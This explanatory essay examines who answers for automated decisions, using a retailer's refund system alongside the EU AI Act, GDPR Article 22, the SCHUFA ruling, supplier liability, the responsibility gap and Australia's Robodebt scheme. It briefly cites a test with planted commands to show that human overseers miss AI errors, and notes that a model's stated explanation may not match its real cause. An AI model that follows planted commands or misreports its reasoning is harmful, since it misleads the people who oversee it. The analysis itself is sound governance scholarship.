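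Knowledge is harder to provide, because a clerk who sees only the system's summary can't notice what it left out. She needs to see the customer's letter and the photograph, and she needs some experience of deciding cases herself, which she loses as the system takes over. Power means that she can reverse a decision without a supervisor's signature or a penalty for slowing the queue.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight to make government algorithms safe. Some ban decisions made without any human involvement. Others require that staff be able to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can do what the policies require. People defer to algorithms in some cases and override them wrongly in others, and neither training nor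 explanations reliably help.

His second, more serious objection is that a policy of human oversight makes a poor algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a system it couldn't otherwise have defended. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was there to stop it. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

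Later experiments support his doubts. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice followed a discriminatory system about as often as a fair one. Anthropic's test with planted commands also supports his doubts.

Human review can still be worth its cost, as it was on the British refund desk. Green argues against assuming a catch rate that nobody has measured.

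### What EU law asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

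Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A company that deploys a hiring system in December 2026 therefore has a year before the duty to appoint competent overseers takes effect.

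Article 26's requirements are close to the test of time, knowledge and power. The "support" it requires could include enough time for each case, but the Act sets no minimum and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Green's objection still applies, because a deployer could appoint a trained and authorised person who misses nearly every error.

The list of high-risk uses doesn't include refunds, but it would include an AI system that the retailer used to assign work to its clerks according to their behaviour, or to rate their performance. The clerks might then have more protection from the retailer's AI than its customers do.

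Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

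Because the rule covers "solely" automated decisions, a firm might seem able to avoid it by having an employee confirm whatever the system recommends. European data protection authorities limited this with guidance that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited it further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

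A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without an explanation of the score, because the lender could name a person who made the decision but couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, claimed it hadn't decided anything.

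In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority, but SCHUFA had real authority through its score, and the court attached the legal duty to real authority. A supplier that sells the retailer a fraud score could be in SCHUFA's position if clerks refuse nearly every claim that scores above a certain number. Losing a $40 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but having an account closed because of the same score might be.

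### Suppliers

Customers usually sue the retailer, because it owes them money. Whether the retailer can recover anything from its supplier depends mainly on the contract between the two companies. Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability along an AI supply chain.

Suppliers of business software commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the retailer pays $100,000 a year, and a faulty update makes the system pay out $400,000 in false claims before anyone notices. Under such a cap, even if the supplier is at fault, it owes at most $100,000 and the retailer bears at least $300,000, although the supplier understands the update best.

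A higher limit on the supplier's liability would give it more reason to be careful, but the supplier would also charge more. It can't control whether the retailer lets its system pay $50 or $50,000 without approval. The sensible bargain makes each side pay for the decisions it controls. The retailer would accept losses from its own settings, and the supplier would accept a higher limit for changes it makes without notice, such as a new default or model version. This works only if the log records who changed what.

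If a retailer uses a tool to carry out a duty that English law doesn't let it delegate, the retailer stays liable to the person harmed. Shoosmiths says the retailer can claim a contribution from the tool's developer. That claim could fail if the tool is a general-purpose model. The taskforce thinks the makers of such models are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses than companies that build an application for a narrow purpose.

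Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. In the UK it probably covers AI only in narrow circumstances, mainly when the AI is part of a physical product, although the Law Commission is reviewing this. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes much further by treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

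The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. A patient harmed by an AI system that renewed the wrong prescription could claim under it, but a customer wrongly refused a refund couldn't. A separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI might have helped such customers, but the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025.

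### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that for some machines no person could fairly be responsible. His 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, argues in four steps:

1. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can then fully predict or control it.
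4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody is fairly responsible. Society must either give up such machines or live with the gap.

Suppose the retailer's system learns from complaints. Customers in one postal district seldom challenge a refusal, so the system starts to refuse more of their claims. No engineer wrote that rule, no manager asked for it, and the clerk no longer sees the cases.

Several philosophers reject the third step or deny that it leads to the fourth. A manager can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but she chose to let it loose. Johannes Himmelreich similarly argued in 2019 that a commander who decides to deploy an autonomous weapon can have enough control over the outcome to be responsible for it.

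That answer works for the postal district if the manager had some reason to expect trouble. She would have by now, since systems that learn from people's reactions are well known to be able to pick up patterns nobody wants. The answer works less well for a failure that a careful manager with good tests could not have imagined.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in 2021 that Matthias had treated several problems as one. They distinguish blame for wrongdoing, the duty to explain one's actions to others, the duty of officials to account to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. A firm that cannot find a guilty person may still be able to name someone who must explain the result and someone who must stop it from happening again. They propose designing systems and organisations so that the system responds to people's reasons and at least one person understands both the system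 and their own responsibility for it.

This seems the most useful reply for an organisation, because duties to explain and to pay can be assigned before anything goes wrong and don't depend on guilt. But John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people who suffer harm often want to punish someone, and that a machine is not a suitable target. They may then punish an employee who doesn't deserve it, as in the moral crumple zone.

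Danaher has since suggested that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. When every option is bad, as in choosing which patient gets the last hospital bed, handing over the decision could spare someone terrible guilt. In a firm, that relief would also encourage managers to delegate too readily, and refusing refunds is not the kind of tragic choice he describes.

### Whether the system could be a legal person

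Perhaps the system itself could be held responsible if nobody else is. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so the status doesn't require a mind or a body. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good the damage they cause, but the Commission never proposed one.

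The case for giving an automated system legal personhood is practical. A customer harmed by a system with five companies behind it could sue the system without first working out which company made the mistake. The system would pay from a fund that those companies had to provide. Contracts would also be clearer, since an agent that agrees a price with another agent would be a party to the deal.

If a retailer turns its refund system into a legal person, victims' compensation depends on how much money the system has. Suppose the retailer gives it $50,000 and it causes $400,000 of damage. The victims lose $350,000, while the retailer keeps what it saved on clerks' wages. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial persons in this way to escape their own liabilities. A law could require the system to have a larger fund or insurance, but it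 could require the same insurance of the retailer without creating a new legal person.

Companies can abuse limited liability too, and the law tolerates that abuse because investment depends on the protection. But a company acts through directors and employees, who can lose their money, jobs or liberty. A system has nothing to lose unless people give it something, and its owner can copy it, delete it or move its work to another system.

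An expert group advising the European Commission concluded in 2019 that AI systems didn't need legal personality, because existing people or organisations could answer for the harm. The UK taskforce starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. Utah, which lets an AI system renew prescriptions, passed a law in 2024 that forbids state bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. Some philosophers would give AI systems rights if they turned out to be conscious, but that argument is about what people owe the systems and wouldn't settle who pays for a wrong refusal.

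### What logs and withdrawn permissions can do

A system can still help people answer for what it does by keeping a log. A useful log records approvals and changes to settings, as well as the model's version, its instructions, the documents it read and what it proposed. With this log, the business owner can tell the customer why she got no refund, and the retailer can show its supplier that the fault began with an update.

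A log can be evidence of who is accountable, but somebody has to read it, and it has to be kept long enough. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, while a German customer usually has at least three years to bring a claim. A lender that deletes its logs after seven months may be unable to explain in court why it refused a loan. A model's explanation of its decision also belongs in the log, but only as another output, because it may not match what caused the decision.

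Withdrawing a permission limits the damage. If the system has been refusing one district's claims, the owner can withdraw its permission to refuse any claim and have clerks decide those cases until engineers find the cause. She doesn't have to prove first that anyone was at fault, just as a manufacturer doesn't wait to establish guilt before recalling a car with bad brakes.

Taking away a refund system's access after an error doesn't punish the system, although people sometimes call this discipline. Punishment imposes something unwelcome on a wrongdoer because of the wrong, usually to express condemnation or to deter. Losing access can't deter the system, because it has nothing to lose. Retraining after an error does change behaviour, as deterrence does, but nobody would call it a penalty if engineers made the same change before any error.

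If permission for the automation is withdrawn, the retailer must pay clerks again, the supplier may lose fees, and the owner must explain the reversal. That prospect can make all three more careful.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt shows that responsibility can become unclear even when a system uses no machine learning. The scheme recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, and its central calculation was simple division.

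Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed no benefit. She then lost her job, earned nothing for the rest of the year and claimed. Dividing her income by the 26 fortnights in a year gives A$1,000 for each one, including those when she truthfully reported earning nothing, so the calculation produces a debt she does not owe.

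Before the scheme, staff who saw a mismatch usually investigated it and could ask employers for pay records. Officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, proposed to remove most of that work. Under the scheme, the computer sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and confirm or correct the figures, sometimes for jobs she had left years earlier. If she didn't, the system averaged her income and raised a debt. The department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak.

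Lawyers in a second department, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet stated that the law didn't need to change. The Royal Commission into the scheme later found that the minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. He rejects that finding.

Warnings came in once the scheme was running. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department about false debts. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging a person's income couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so his reasoning never reached a higher court, and the department went on averaging other people's incomes. Taylor and Carney knew what was wrong, but neither had the authority to stop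 the scheme.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ended after the government conceded in court in November 2019 that one woman's debt was invalid. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. It agreed to repay the money it had collected and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

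The Royal Commission heard from families whose relatives had killed themselves after receiving debts. In July 2023 it reported that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A royal commission can't punish anyone, so this one referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter.

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. It named two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. It could fine, reprimand or demote only those who still worked for the government, so people who had left faced a published finding at most. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission. In February 2025 it agreed to investigate them, after its inspector criticised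 how it had handled a conflict of interest.

| Step | Who held the decision right | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing to remove the checks, 2014–15 | Senior officials | Some officials, through conduct findings in 2024 |
| Ratifying the scheme, 2015 | Ministers in Cabinet | Ministers, through public criticism in 2023 |
| Raising each debt, 2016–19 | Nobody for the single case, since the system applied the officials' rule | Recipients, who had to disprove the debt or pay it |
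| Hearing appeals, from 2017 | Tribunal members, one case at a time | The department, which lost cases and kept the scheme |
| Repaying and compensating, from 2020 | The government, under pressure from the courts | Taxpayers |

Officials could predict exactly what the division would produce, and they had legal advice about it, so Matthias's responsibility gap can't explain any of this. Recipients answered within weeks, while officials and ministers answered after eight or nine years, if at all. The retailer could shorten that delay by sending every successful appeal to someone who has the right to restore the clerk's approval.

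### The refund desk at three levels

The table applies these rules to the ordinary case of a customer refused money she is owed, at a retailer that has named a business owner for its refund system. The customer can turn to the retailer at every level of automation. At higher levels, the clerk can no longer explain the refusal, so the owner needs the log for what the clerk would have known.

| | Advice | Action with approval | Action alone |
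| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who decides** | The clerk | The clerk in form, and the system in practice if she has no time to check | The system, under limits that the owner approved |
| **Who can intervene** | The clerk, by ignoring the advice | The clerk, before the decision takes effect, and the owner, by changing the system's permissions | The owner, by withdrawing permission, and a clerk on appeal if the customer complains |
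| **Who explains** | The clerk for the case, and the owner for the quality of the advice | The clerk if she had the time, knowledge and power to refuse, and otherwise the owner | The owner, using the log and information that the supplier must provide |
| **Who pays** | The retailer | The retailer, which may recover part from the supplier if the contract allows | The retailer, with the same claim on the supplier, and the owner through her bonus if the retailer has arranged it |
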